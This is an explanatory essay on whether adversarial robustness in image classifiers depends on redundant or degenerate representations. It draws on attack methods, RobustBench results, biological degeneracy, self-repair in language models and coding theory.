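# Does adversarial robustness require redundant representations that look inefficient?

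## The claim, its premises and the terms it needs

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most in image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The standard small test is CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences against adversarial attacks, an ordinary network of a widely used design, WideResNet-28-10, classifies 94.78% of the test photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker can change each colour value in a photograph by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, although the photograph almost always looks the same to a person.

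Researchers still disagree about why this happens. Some think a system can classify inputs reliably under attack only if it keeps many overlapping, partly redundant cues, and that training which rewards efficiency removes the extra ones. A cue here is any property of an input that predicts the right answer, such as pointed ears, whiskers or fur texture for a cat. The ears may be enough to recognise a cat in clean photographs, but if an attacker disguises them, a system that relies on ears alone has no other cue to correct the mistake. This explanation combines several claims that need different evidence, and separating them requires defining some terms.

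### What an attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, even though the correct answer has not changed. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. For a classifier f and an input x, an altered input x′ is an adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and the distance between x and x′ is below a limit ε. The limit and the distance measure together make up the threat model, which defines the changes an attacker may make. Three ways of measuring distance are common. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1.

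The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number. With ε = 8/255, a colour value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and all 3,072 values can change at once. The l2 distance is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With ε = 0.5, the attacker can change one number by half its range, or change every number by about 0.009, a little over 2 steps out of 255. Changing every number by the full 8/255 gives an l2 distance of 1.74, more than three times that limit. The l0 distance counts how many positions differ, however large the differences. With a limit of 20 pixels, an attacker can change any 20 of the 1,024 positions to any colour. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), four defences against such sparse attacks kept between 61% and 66% accuracy at a sparsity level of 20.

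Changes this small matter because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier's score for "cat" were a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers, with each weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Moving each number by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by only 0.0003 per number, but by 0.96 in total. Real networks are not weighted sums, but they behave roughly like one over short distances, and attackers exploit this.

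### Attacks, robust accuracy and adversarial training

The attacker's main tool is the gradient. A network's loss is a penalty for wrong answers; the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for every colour value, the rate at which the penalty would rise if that value went up. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses it repeatedly. Writing δ for the change so far and g for the gradient, each step for an l-infinity attack is

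δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, +ε).

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) generate training attacks using ten PGD steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. Without the random starting point that PGD normally adds, a colour value of 100 would go to 102, 104, 106 and 108 if the gradient kept pointing upward, and clipping would hold it at 108 for the remaining six steps. If the gradient changed sign along the way, the value would move back down.

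Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, work through an example with 50 photographs and one defended network. The network classifies 46 correctly before any attack. One improved version of PGD fools it on 19 of these, leaving 27, and a second version, with a different loss, fools it on one more. Robust accuracy on the sample is then 26 out of 50, or 52%, compared with the 58% measured earlier with plain PGD. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound, because a better attack could fool the model on more inputs. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as its standard test.

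Adversarial training, the defence with the best record, trains a model on attacked inputs generated against it as it learns. Formally it looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where y is the correct label. Say a network gives a cat photograph a probability of 0.9 of being a cat, a loss of 0.11. PGD finds a change that pushes the probability down to 0.2, a loss of 1.61. Ordinary training would hardly bother with this photograph. Adversarial training corrects the network for the 1.61, then attacks the corrected network afresh. The price is computation: Bartoldson and colleagues put a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times the cost of a regular one.

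The robustness a network gains from adversarial training is specific to the threat model it trained on. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on photographs with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three networks with l-infinity training classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but it shows that "robust" is nearly meaningless without a stated threat model.

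### Gradient masking

A defence can score well by preventing wrong answers or by preventing the attacker from finding them. Gradient masking does the second. Adversarial examples still lie close to the original input, but the gradient does not point towards them. For example, a model might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before it classifies an image. Values of 100 and 101 both round to 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. But 105, which is well within the limit of 8, rounds to 112. The attack fails even though the model is as vulnerable as before, perhaps more so.

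Defences therefore need to be tested with adaptive attacks, which people design against one particular defence using knowledge of how it works. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a method that feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and pools predictions from several layers. On 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes limited to 8/255, the defence's accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that the pooling rule and the noise were hiding the gradient. When they crafted attacks on a copy of the model that replaced the pooling rule with a plain average, and then used them on the original, accuracy fell to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and further tuning to 11.3%. Adaptive attacks can also contain mistakes,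 and Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found a bug in an earlier version of this evaluation that had let the changes exceed the limit.

Even the top entries on the RobustBench leaderboard need to be tested with attacks adapted to the defence. MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal activity, raised one network's score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that supplied a substitute gradient for the added operation brought the score down to 73.10%, slightly below that of the plain network. For this reason, RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure, and Croce and colleagues exclude defences that rely on randomness or on gradients that are generally zero. Any experiment on redundancy that reports only standard attacks deserves the same suspicion, especially when the redundancy comes with noise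 or an unusual voting rule.

### Where robustness stands in 2026

ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. In spring 2026, the best entries that Croce and colleagues listed compared with ordinary networks as follows.

| Test and limit | Best robust entry, clean images | Best robust entry, under attack | Ordinary network, clean images | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
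| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0.00% |

In 2018 the network that made PGD training the standard method reached 44.04% on the first of these tests. The ImageNet list is out of date. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports raising the earlier l-infinity record by 11.4 points with a very large network and web-scale data. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 71.54% under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*.

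The table makes the robust networks look better on clean images than they should, because the ordinary networks in it are old and fairly small. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with the best standard ones. On clean images, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the l-infinity limit trail the best standard model by 5.85 points, and the ten most robust ImageNet models trail by 13.06. The attacked scores are also in doubt, because the leading CIFAR-10 entry trained on 300 million synthetic images. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues) suggests that such images may inflate results because they are similar to the test set.

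A robust accuracy of 100% is not the right target either. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, however much computation goes into training. In a small human study, they estimated that people also get about 90% on the attacked images. The attack had in effect changed the correct answer for roughly one image in ten, so those images were not adversarial examples by the definition above.

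Large models that combine vision and language have the same problem. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked the images given to LLaVA-1.5, an open model that joins an image encoder to a language model. With the usual encoder, performance under strong attack fell to near zero. Encoders with large-scale adversarial pretraining on images and text did much better, gaining 11.7% in question-answering accuracy under attack over earlier robust encoders. Adversarially training the whole model, starting from an ordinary encoder, made it worse on both clean and attacked images. Random transformations of the image raised the undefended model's performance under attack to about the level of the robust models, but the attack was not adaptive, because the attacker did not know about the transformations.

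### The three premises

With these terms in hand, the argument from economy comes to this:

1. Robust recognition needs several partly overlapping cues.
2. A representation that holds them scores as inefficient.
3. Training that rewards efficiency removes them.

The conclusion that efficiency and robustness conflict depends on all of the premises. A network might need ten cues to be robust but store them compactly, in which case the second premise is false and an efficient trainer has no reason to remove any of them. Or the extra cues might look wasteful but survive training because they still improve performance on the training data.

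The claim has three readings, depending on what "needs" means. If redundancy is required, every robust system has it, and a single robust system without it refutes the claim. This reading must also set a minimum accuracy, because a classifier that answers "cat" to everything uses no cues and no attack can change its answer. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test set, its robust accuracy is 10%. If redundancy is merely helpful, adding it while holding everything else fixed should raise robust accuracy, and only an experiment that adds or removes it can test this. The weakest reading is that redundancy tends to occur in robust systems. It might then be a by-product of adversarial training, or of the large networks and data sets that go with it. Such a tendency is weak evidence that robustness needs redundancy. On RobustBench, for example, very wide, deep networks rank highest,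 yet a small network of the ResNet-18 family, trained with 100 million synthetic images, scores 58.50%, far above the larger network that scored 44.04% in 2018.

Stevinson and colleagues argue that efficient encoding can make a network vulnerable, specifically through superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. They treat superposition as a sufficient cause of vulnerability, not a necessary one. Their argument lends some support to the third premise. It neither supports nor undermines the first, because a network could avoid superposition and still rely on a single cue.

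### Cues, units and parameters

Redundancy means that the same information is carried more than once. In a neural network, the redundancy may be among the cues in the input, the units inside the network, or its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A network can easily have one kind without another. Two identical units that both respond to pointed ears are redundant, but they depend on the same cue, so an attacker who disguises the ears disrupts both. A single unit can add up evidence from ears, whiskers and fur, which gives redundancy among cues but none among units.

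A model uses cues efficiently if it gets its answers from as few of them as possible. If ears alone give 95% accuracy and whiskers add nothing on clean photographs, the efficient model ignores whiskers. Whether it is also more fragile than a model that uses both depends on what the attacker can do to ears and whiskers together.

A unit is a single artificial neuron or channel, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, usually modelled as a direction in its activations. For example, "fur" might correspond to 0.6 on one unit plus 0.8 on another, with neither unit representing fur by itself. Cues are properties of the images, so the network may have no feature for a good cue. Effective dimension is the number of directions that carry most of the variation in a representation. One common measure, the participation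 ratio, takes the variance along each independent direction and divides the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. A hundred directions with equal variance give 100, while two directions with variances 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because one of them carries 90% of the variance.

"Efficient" can mean using few units or using few dimensions, and these can conflict. A hundred units that all copy one signal have an effective dimension of 1, so the design is compact in dimensions but wasteful in units, since 99 of them could be removed. Adding distinct cues, by contrast, tends to raise the effective dimension. So whether a finding that robust networks use more or fewer dimensions supports the second premise depends on which meaning of "efficient" the researchers had in mind.

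Claims about a network's internal structure need internal measurements, because robust accuracy is no guide to that structure. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on handwritten digits and measured how far an attack moved each network's internal activations. The networks trained against the l-infinity attack lost the least accuracy when tested against it, but at medium and higher attack strengths their activations moved the furthest among the defended networks. The networks were tiny and the attacks took a single step, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

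A network is efficient in parameters if it has few of them or needs few. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If its outputs are all mixtures of just 10 underlying signals, two thin layers with 20,000 weights in total can replace it. The original layer is then highly compressible, meaning that engineers can prune it or reduce its rank with little loss of ordinary accuracy. It may still pass on every cue the task offers. Among the pressures toward efficiency, pruning acts on parameters, a narrow layer acts on dimensions, and a routine penalty on large weights can act on both to some extent. Stevinson and colleagues found that this penalty alone, without any narrow layer, can reduce the number of dimensions in a network's representation.

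## Redundancy and degeneracy in biology and in networks

Biologists had a theory of how overlapping parts protect a living system well before anyone studied adversarial examples. Much of it goes back to a 2001 review by Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, who separated two often confused arrangements. Redundancy means identical parts that do the same job, while degeneracy means structurally different parts that can do the same job. (The word "degeneracy" doesn't imply decline here. It comes from quantum physics, where two different states are degenerate if they have the same energy.) Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues (2010), in *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, compare a boat with twin engines to a boat with sails and oars. If one engine breaks down, the other can replace it, but a tank of bad fuel stops both, whereas sails and oars share no such weakness.

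Both boats are redundant in the broad sense of the previous section, because each has more than one way of doing the same thing. Biologists usually reserve the word "redundancy" for copies, and the difference between copies and overlaps matters more than the amount of either.

### Copies and overlaps in living things

Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, adds to the definition that degenerate parts must each have several functions, so that they can replace one another in some conditions and do different things in others. For example, cells can break down glucose through glycolysis or the pentose phosphate pathway. Either can substitute for the other if necessary, but their overall effects on the cell differ. The heart's pacemaker cells, by contrast, are copies that all do one job. Whitacre notes that engineers usually prefer copies, because a part with a single fixed job is easier to understand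 and control. A trained neural network fits neither pattern neatly, since nobody assigns jobs to its units.

The genetic code is the standard example of degeneracy. Cells read a gene three chemical letters at a time, and most of the amino acids that make up proteins correspond to several of these triplets. Four of leucine's six triplets, CUU, CUC, CUA and CUG, differ only in the last letter, so a mutation there leaves the protein unchanged, while a mutation in their middle letter always gives a different amino acid. The code therefore protects against some changes but not others, much as adversarial training does. It also only just meets Whitacre's stricter condition. Subramaniam, Pan and Cluzel reported in 2013 that environmental changes can make bacteria produce different amounts of protein from triplets that normally do the same job.

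Eve Marder and colleagues built computer models of the pyloric circuit, a small group of neurons that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. In two of these models, reprinted in *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023), the rhythms look almost the same, although the strengths of the ion channels and synapses differ greatly. Recordings show that living animals with different underlying circuits also produce the same rhythm. Heating the animals exposes these differences, because the rhythm stays stable in some animals but not in others.

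Marder's models show that many different circuits can produce the same rhythm, but not that any single animal has a spare circuit. Bernard suggests that a circuit might shift to another configuration if a channel failed, but he offers this only as an illustration. He also warns that some components, such as the proteins of the ribosome, are indispensable. The closest parallel in machine learning is a set of networks that work differently internally but reach the same accuracy on clean images. Some of these networks may be more robust than others, but we can't tell which from their clean accuracy.

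### Networked buffering

A part can stand in for another that does the same job. Whitacre and Bender (2010) argue in *Networked buffering* that degenerate parts can also help with jobs they cannot do themselves, through a chain of substitutions.

Suppose a system has four jobs, A, B, C and D, and four parts that can each do two of the jobs but only one at a time. In a degenerate system, the parts can do A or B, B or C, C or D, and D or A. In a purely redundant system, two parts can do A or B and the other two can do C or D. In both systems, two parts can do each job, and both systems work when each job needs one part. Now suppose A is no longer needed and C needs two parts. In the degenerate system, the part that was doing A switches to B, which frees the part that was doing B to switch to C. The spare capacity from A can be used for C even though no part can do both jobs. The redundant system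 fails because C and D now need three parts and only two can do them, while a part that can do A or B sits idle.

Whitacre and Bender tested the idea in a simulation of genes and proteins, in which each protein could bind to two kinds of target. Degenerate systems kept working after many more combinations of gene loss than redundant ones, and this advantage grew with the size of the system. The researchers then let only proteins that shared a function with the lost ones respond. This didn't affect the redundant systems, but it reduced the degenerate systems' robustness to the same level. Roughly half of the degenerate systems' robustness had therefore come from longer chains of proteins, including some that shared no function with the lost ones. The proteins were abstract, but Whitacre and Bender also cite an estimate that distributed effects, not duplicate genes, account for more than half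 of real genes' robustness to mutation.

These results support the argument from economy less than one might expect. The degenerate and redundant systems had the same total capabilities, so the extra robustness required no extra parts. Whitacre and Bender conclude that robustness has no obvious trade-off with efficient use of resources. That counts against the second premise, that a representation with overlapping cues must score as inefficient. The gain also depends on parts that change function when conditions change. A trained classifier has fixed weights. Its units respond differently to different inputs, but no process reassigns their functions when something goes wrong.

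### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

In 1999 Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed a way to put numbers on both properties. Their measures use mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Write I(S; O) for the information that a set of parts S carries about a system's output O. For a system X with n parts,

redundancy = [ sum of I(part; O) over all single parts ] − I(X; O)

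degeneracy = sum over k from 1 to n of [ average I(k parts; O) − (k/n) · I(X; O) ].

Redundancy is the sum of the information each part carries separately, minus the information the whole carries. Degeneracy compares the information carried by groups of parts, across all group sizes, with what they would carry if the parts divided the information equally and without overlap. Under that even split, a group of k out of n parts would carry k/n of the total. Degeneracy is positive when groups carry more than that on average.

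A small example shows how the measures differ. Suppose the output is two fair coin flips, a and b. A copy design has the parts a, a and b. A parity design has the parts a, b and a XOR b, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. In both designs, each part carries 1 bit about the output and the three parts together carry 2 bits, so redundancy is 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

The pairs differ. In the copy design, the two copies of a carry only 1 bit between them, while the other two pairs carry 2 bits each, for an average of 5/3. In the parity design every pair carries the full 2 bits, because any two parts determine the third. Degeneracy therefore comes to

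copy: (1 − 2/3) + (5/3 − 4/3) + (2 − 2) = 2/3

parity: (1 − 2/3) + (2 − 4/3) + (2 − 2) = 1.

If the copy design loses b, half the information is gone, whereas the parity design can lose any one part without losing information. Duplicating both flips gives the same protection but requires a fourth part.

| Parts | Redundancy | Degeneracy | Survives the loss of any one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, b | 1 bit | 2/3 | No |
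| a, b, a XOR b | 1 bit | 1 | Yes |
| a, a, b, b | 2 bits | 5/3 | Yes |

The last row shows that a higher degeneracy score need not mean a more robust system, particularly when the systems differ in size. Four plain copies score higher than the parity design, although they give the same guarantee and are structurally identical to each other.

The example also leaves out the injection of noise. Mutual information has no direction, so it cannot separate a part that influences the output from one that merely varies along with it. The full method therefore injects random noise into each group of parts and measures how much information the output then shares with that group. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, applied it to simulated gene networks of ten on-off nodes, five of which served as the output. At first, degeneracy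 rose as they cut connections, whereas a measure of backup should fall. They suspected that the activity of cut-off nodes had stopped changing and that the measure counted this as robustness. When they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, degeneracy fell with cutting as expected.

Size is a more serious obstacle. A network of 100 on-off nodes has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30, and Kocaoglu and Alexander point out that a simulation would have to visit each one at least once. The calculation is therefore infeasible for an image classifier. *Shannon invariants* (2025) offers averages that researchers can compute without working out the detailed structure, including average degrees of redundancy and vulnerability. The degree of redundancy reflects how far several variables give access to the same information. For large networks, though, most of what researchers know about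 backup comes from the cruder method of removing a part and observing what happens.

### Self-repair in language models

Researchers call this removal ablation, and they have used it to find something close to degeneracy in language models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by passing text through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and layers called MLPs process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, which the model converts at the end into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

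McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion parameters on factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different prompt, and measured how far the logit of the model's preferred answer fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's own direct contribution, even though the ablation also deprived later layers of that layer's original output. In their worked examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after the ablation and made up part of the loss.

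The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so training with missing units cannot explain the effect. However, some of the compensation came from reduced suppression rather than backup. Certain late MLP layers normally lower the preferred answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the attention layer's contribution was removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied smaller components, single attention heads, and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the part of a removed head's direct contribution that does not show up as a drop in the final logit. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later heads, across several model families and sizes.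 It was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Some tokens showed hardly any, while for others the correct logit rose after the head was removed.

Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from LayerNorm, a step that divides the running total by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the total, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. With S for the divisor before the ablation and S′ for the divisor after it,

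change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · (old logit) + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct contribution).

Say the old logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the model has "repaired" 0.19 of the 0.5 although no other part took over the head's work. Someone who measured only the final loss in an ablation experiment would mistake this for the work of a redundant component.

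The effect that remains after that correction still counts against a simple version of the third premise, because training left some overlap among the models' parts even though nobody trained them to survive the loss of a layer. Rushing and Nanda favour a tentative explanation called iterative inference, in which each layer nudges the running total towards a better prediction. If an earlier layer contributes less, later layers have more to correct, which produces self-repair as a side effect. This overlap is among units and layers, and it doesn't show whether the models also rely on overlapping cues in the text.

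### From damage to attack

The biological evidence concerns parts that fail and conditions that vary. Ay and Krakauer, for instance, measure the robustness of biological networks by knocking out nodes. The self-repair experiments also change the inside of a model but not its prompt. An adversarial attack instead changes the input, while every part of the model works as it should.

In the parity design, whose parts hold a, b and a XOR b, any two parts can restore a missing third. If a part instead gives a false value, the three become inconsistent, which reveals an error but not its location. Correcting the error would take a longer error-correcting code. But if an attacker changes a to 1 − a before any part reads it, the parts become 1 − a, b and (1 − a) XOR b, which are consistent but give the wrong answer. More parts computed from the same a and b would not help, however varied they were.

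A system can even withstand the worst possible damage of a given size and still be easy to fool. Suppose the weighted sum from the previous section, whose "cat" score an attacker could shift by up to 0.96, scores a cat photograph 0.7 above the threshold. Deleting one of the 3,072 weights changes the score by at most 0.01, so the classifier survives the loss of any 50 weights, even if an attacker chooses them. The classifier tolerates ablation because each contribution is small, but an attack on the input can still succeed because it can change all the contributions at once.

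Whitacre discusses highly optimised tolerance, a theory that predicts this sort of mismatch. It holds that as evolution makes organisms robust to common conditions, it also makes them sensitive to rarer ones, and that these sensitivities can be devastating. Ordinary image classifiers fit the description fairly well, since they cope with most natural photographs and fail on changes that would almost never arise by chance. But the theory was not about classifiers, and the resemblance alone does not establish that their weaknesses have the same origin.

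Defenders of the analogy can fairly reply that biology does have opponents. The immune system faces microbes that evolve to evade it, and it is highly degenerate. Tieri and colleagues describe evidence that each receptor on a T cell, a type of white blood cell, can recognise many microbial fragments, and that the receptors' ranges overlap. Immunologists had long believed that each receptor recognised only one fragment. Tieri and colleagues add that a system with one receptor for every target would have required too much mass, energy and response time, so overlap is more efficient here. Another family, the toll-like receptors, has only ten members in humans, which together can detect most if not all microbes. Whitacre and Bender explain that such an arrangement should offer protection because parts that differ somewhat also have somewhat different weaknesses, so an attack is less likely to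 threaten all of them at once.

This reply avoids the problem with the parity design because the overlapping detectors respond to different properties of the invader. In classifier terms, this is redundancy among cues as well as among units. The first premise depends on this kind of redundancy, and neither the pyloric circuit nor self-repair in language models is evidence for it.

However, the immune system has a weak point where signals from the ten toll-like receptors pass through just four adaptor molecules before fanning out to more than 500 genes. Tieri and colleagues call this shape a bow tie and warn that a focused attack on its narrow core can disable the whole system or make it cause harm. A microbe that interferes with the core doesn't have to evade each receptor. Similarly, an image classifier might detect ears, whiskers and fur separately but then add them into a single score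 for "cat", which a gradient attack targets directly.

The immune system learns during an infection and remembers earlier ones, while a deployed classifier usually stays fixed as the attacker tries one change after another. This weakens the argument that detectors with different weaknesses make a system robust. An attack chosen without regard to the detectors may well fail against some of them, but an adaptive attacker looks for a single change that fools enough of them at once. Diversity protects a fixed classifier only if the threat model allows no such change.

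## When more cues help against an attacker

How much an extra cue helps depends on how much work it adds for the attacker. For a simple classifier that pools k equally good cues, we can calculate this in a few lines, and the answer differs for each threat model.

### What k equal cues buy

Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Each cue is a number

x_i = y · m + noise,

where m is the strength of the cue. The noise is random, with a standard deviation of 1, and independent from one cue to the next. The classifier averages the k cues and answers with the sign of the average.

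Averaging leaves the signal at m but shrinks the noise to 1/√k, so the margin is m√k standard deviations. If the noise follows a normal curve, the accuracy is Φ(m√k), where Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z standard deviations. With m = 1, the accuracy is 84.1% with one cue and 99.87% with nine.

An attacker pushes the cues in a chosen direction. For a typical cat, the noise averages out to zero and the k cues add up to km. An l2 attacker with budget ε does best by lowering every cue by ε/√k, which lowers the sum by ε√k, so the sum reaches zero at ε = m√k. An l-infinity attacker can lower every cue by the full ε, which lowers the sum by kε, so the sum reaches zero at ε = m regardless of k.

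In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) prove the general rule for weighted sums, which is that the tolerated change equals the score's distance from the threshold divided by the size of the weights. For an l-infinity attacker, size means the sum of the weights' absolute values, and for an l2 attacker it means their Euclidean length. Going from one cue to k multiplies both the score and the sum of absolute values by k, but multiplies the Euclidean length by only √k.

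A different attacker can replace a fixed number of cues with any values. Averaging then fails because one cue set to −1,000,000 outweighs all the others. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, note that every linear classifier fails completely against this attacker. A majority vote, which counts only the sign of each cue, is still correct if all k cues were right to begin with and fewer than k/2 are corrupted.

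| Cues (m = 1) | Margin against random noise | l2 change tolerated | l-infinity change tolerated | Corrupted cues a vote survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 49 |

The l2 gain is more fragile than it looks in the table. In both the l2 and the l-infinity attack, the smallest successful change moves every cue by m. Extra cues make this harder for the l2 attacker only because the l2 limit applies to the combined change across all cues. If somebody adds cues by doubling the image resolution, and the l2 limit rises to allow the same change per pixel, the gain disappears.

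The constant l-infinity column describes a typical input. Over all inputs, accuracy under an l-infinity attack of size ε is Φ((m − ε)√k). With ε = 0.5, one cue gives 69.1%, nine give 93.3% and a hundred give nearly 100%. With ε = 1.5, one cue gives 30.9%, nine give 6.7% and a hundred give nearly 0%. Adding cues lowers accuracy in the second case because pooling amplifies whatever the cues have in common, and an attacker who can move each cue by more than its strength can reverse the signal they share.

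This is why tests with random noise are misleading. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that linear classifiers tolerate larger random changes than adversarial ones, by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. This is because a random change mostly cancels out in the sum. With 100 cues of strength 1, an attacker needs a change of length 10, but a random change must be about 100 long to do the same damage.

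Independence matters even without an attacker. If every pair of cues has a noise correlation of 0.1, the margin for 100 cues falls from 10 to about 3.0, and adding more cues cannot raise it above 3.2.

### Erasures and errors

The last column of the table has a close parallel in coding theory, the study of how to send messages reliably through a faulty channel. An error-correcting code turns each message into a longer string, and its distance D is the smallest number of positions in which any two valid strings differ. Such a code can repair up to D − 1 erasures (missing symbols) but only (D − 1)/2 errors (changed symbols), rounded down (Zuckerman, 2018, *Lecture Notes on Coding Theory*).

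Sending one bit nine times gives a code of distance 9. The bit can still be recovered if eight copies go missing, but the code can correct only four flipped copies, because after five flips most of the copies are wrong. A flipped copy does more harm than a missing one because it adds evidence for the wrong answer. Knocking out a gene is more like losing a copy, which is called an erasure, while an adversarial change produces errors. The parity design of the previous section has a distance of only 2, so it can restore a missing part but not correct a false one.

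Copying is also a poor use of extra length. A Reed–Solomon code treats the message as the coefficients of a polynomial and sends the polynomial's values at many points. It can turn 50 numbers into 100 with a distance of 51, enough to repair any 50 erasures or any 25 errors. Sending each of the 50 numbers twice takes the same space but has a distance of only 2, so two badly placed erasures can destroy a number for good. The amount of redundancy therefore says little about the protection it gives, which weakens the second premise, that a representation with enough overlap must look wasteful. The parallel has a limit, though. A sender encodes the message before the channel corrupts it, whereas a classifier receives the picture after the attacker has changed it and must use whatever overlap the picture happened to contain. (Codes on the output side, where the designer does choose the strings,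 come up again with ensembles.)

Real cues are also sometimes wrong before anyone attacks. With m = 1, each cue has the right sign 84% of the time, so a vote of 100 cues typically starts at 84 to 16. The majority then stays correct through 33 corruptions, compared with 49 if every cue started out right. Weaker cues give far less protection. With 10,000 cues of strength 0.01 each, the vote starts at about 5,040 to 4,960, and an attacker can force a tie by flipping 40 votes.

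Voting is not the best rule for such cues, but even the best rule can fail when an attacker corrupts a small fraction of them. Delgosha and colleagues studied d cues, each of strength 1/√d, which keeps the best classifier's clean accuracy at 84.1% for any d. They replaced the plain sum with a truncated sum, which discards the largest and smallest terms before adding the rest. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the effect of the attack vanishes as d grows if the attacker corrupts far fewer than √d cues, but no classifier does much better than guessing if the attacker corrupts far more. This threshold is 1% of the cues when there are 10,000 and 0.1% when there are a million.

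In another of Delgosha and colleagues' examples, one cue has strength d^(−1/3) and the others are weaker, at about d^(−1/2). Their guarantee improves if the classifier ignores the strongest cue, because the attacker gains most from corrupting the cue that the classifier relies on most. The classifier can neutralise up to roughly d^(1/3) corruptions if it uses that cue, and up to roughly d^(1/2) if it doesn't. For a million cues, those limits are roughly 100 and 1,000.

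### When the overlapping cues are the weakness

Against an l-infinity attacker, the advice can be the opposite. In the best-known model of this, from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), the classifier gets one strong cue and d weak ones. The strong cue is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak cue has strength η, which can be as low as 3/√d, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

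With d = 10,000, each weak cue has a strength of 0.03 and is right 51.2% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time, more often than the strong cue. If an attacker shifts every cue by 0.06 toward the wrong class, a small change compared with noise of size 1, the weak cues' average for a cat moves from +0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. Flipping the strong cue would take a change of at least 1, so a classifier that uses it alone stays at 95%.

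Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this model, any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, however it combines the cues. In outline, the attack makes an ordinary cat look exactly like a dog whose strong cue is wrong. Such misleading inputs make up 5% of the data. A classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it must answer "dog" on at least four fifths of these dogs. It then also answers "dog" on at least four fifths of the attacked cats, because they look the same. Inputs whose strong cue is right make up 95% of the data, and under attack the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of the total.

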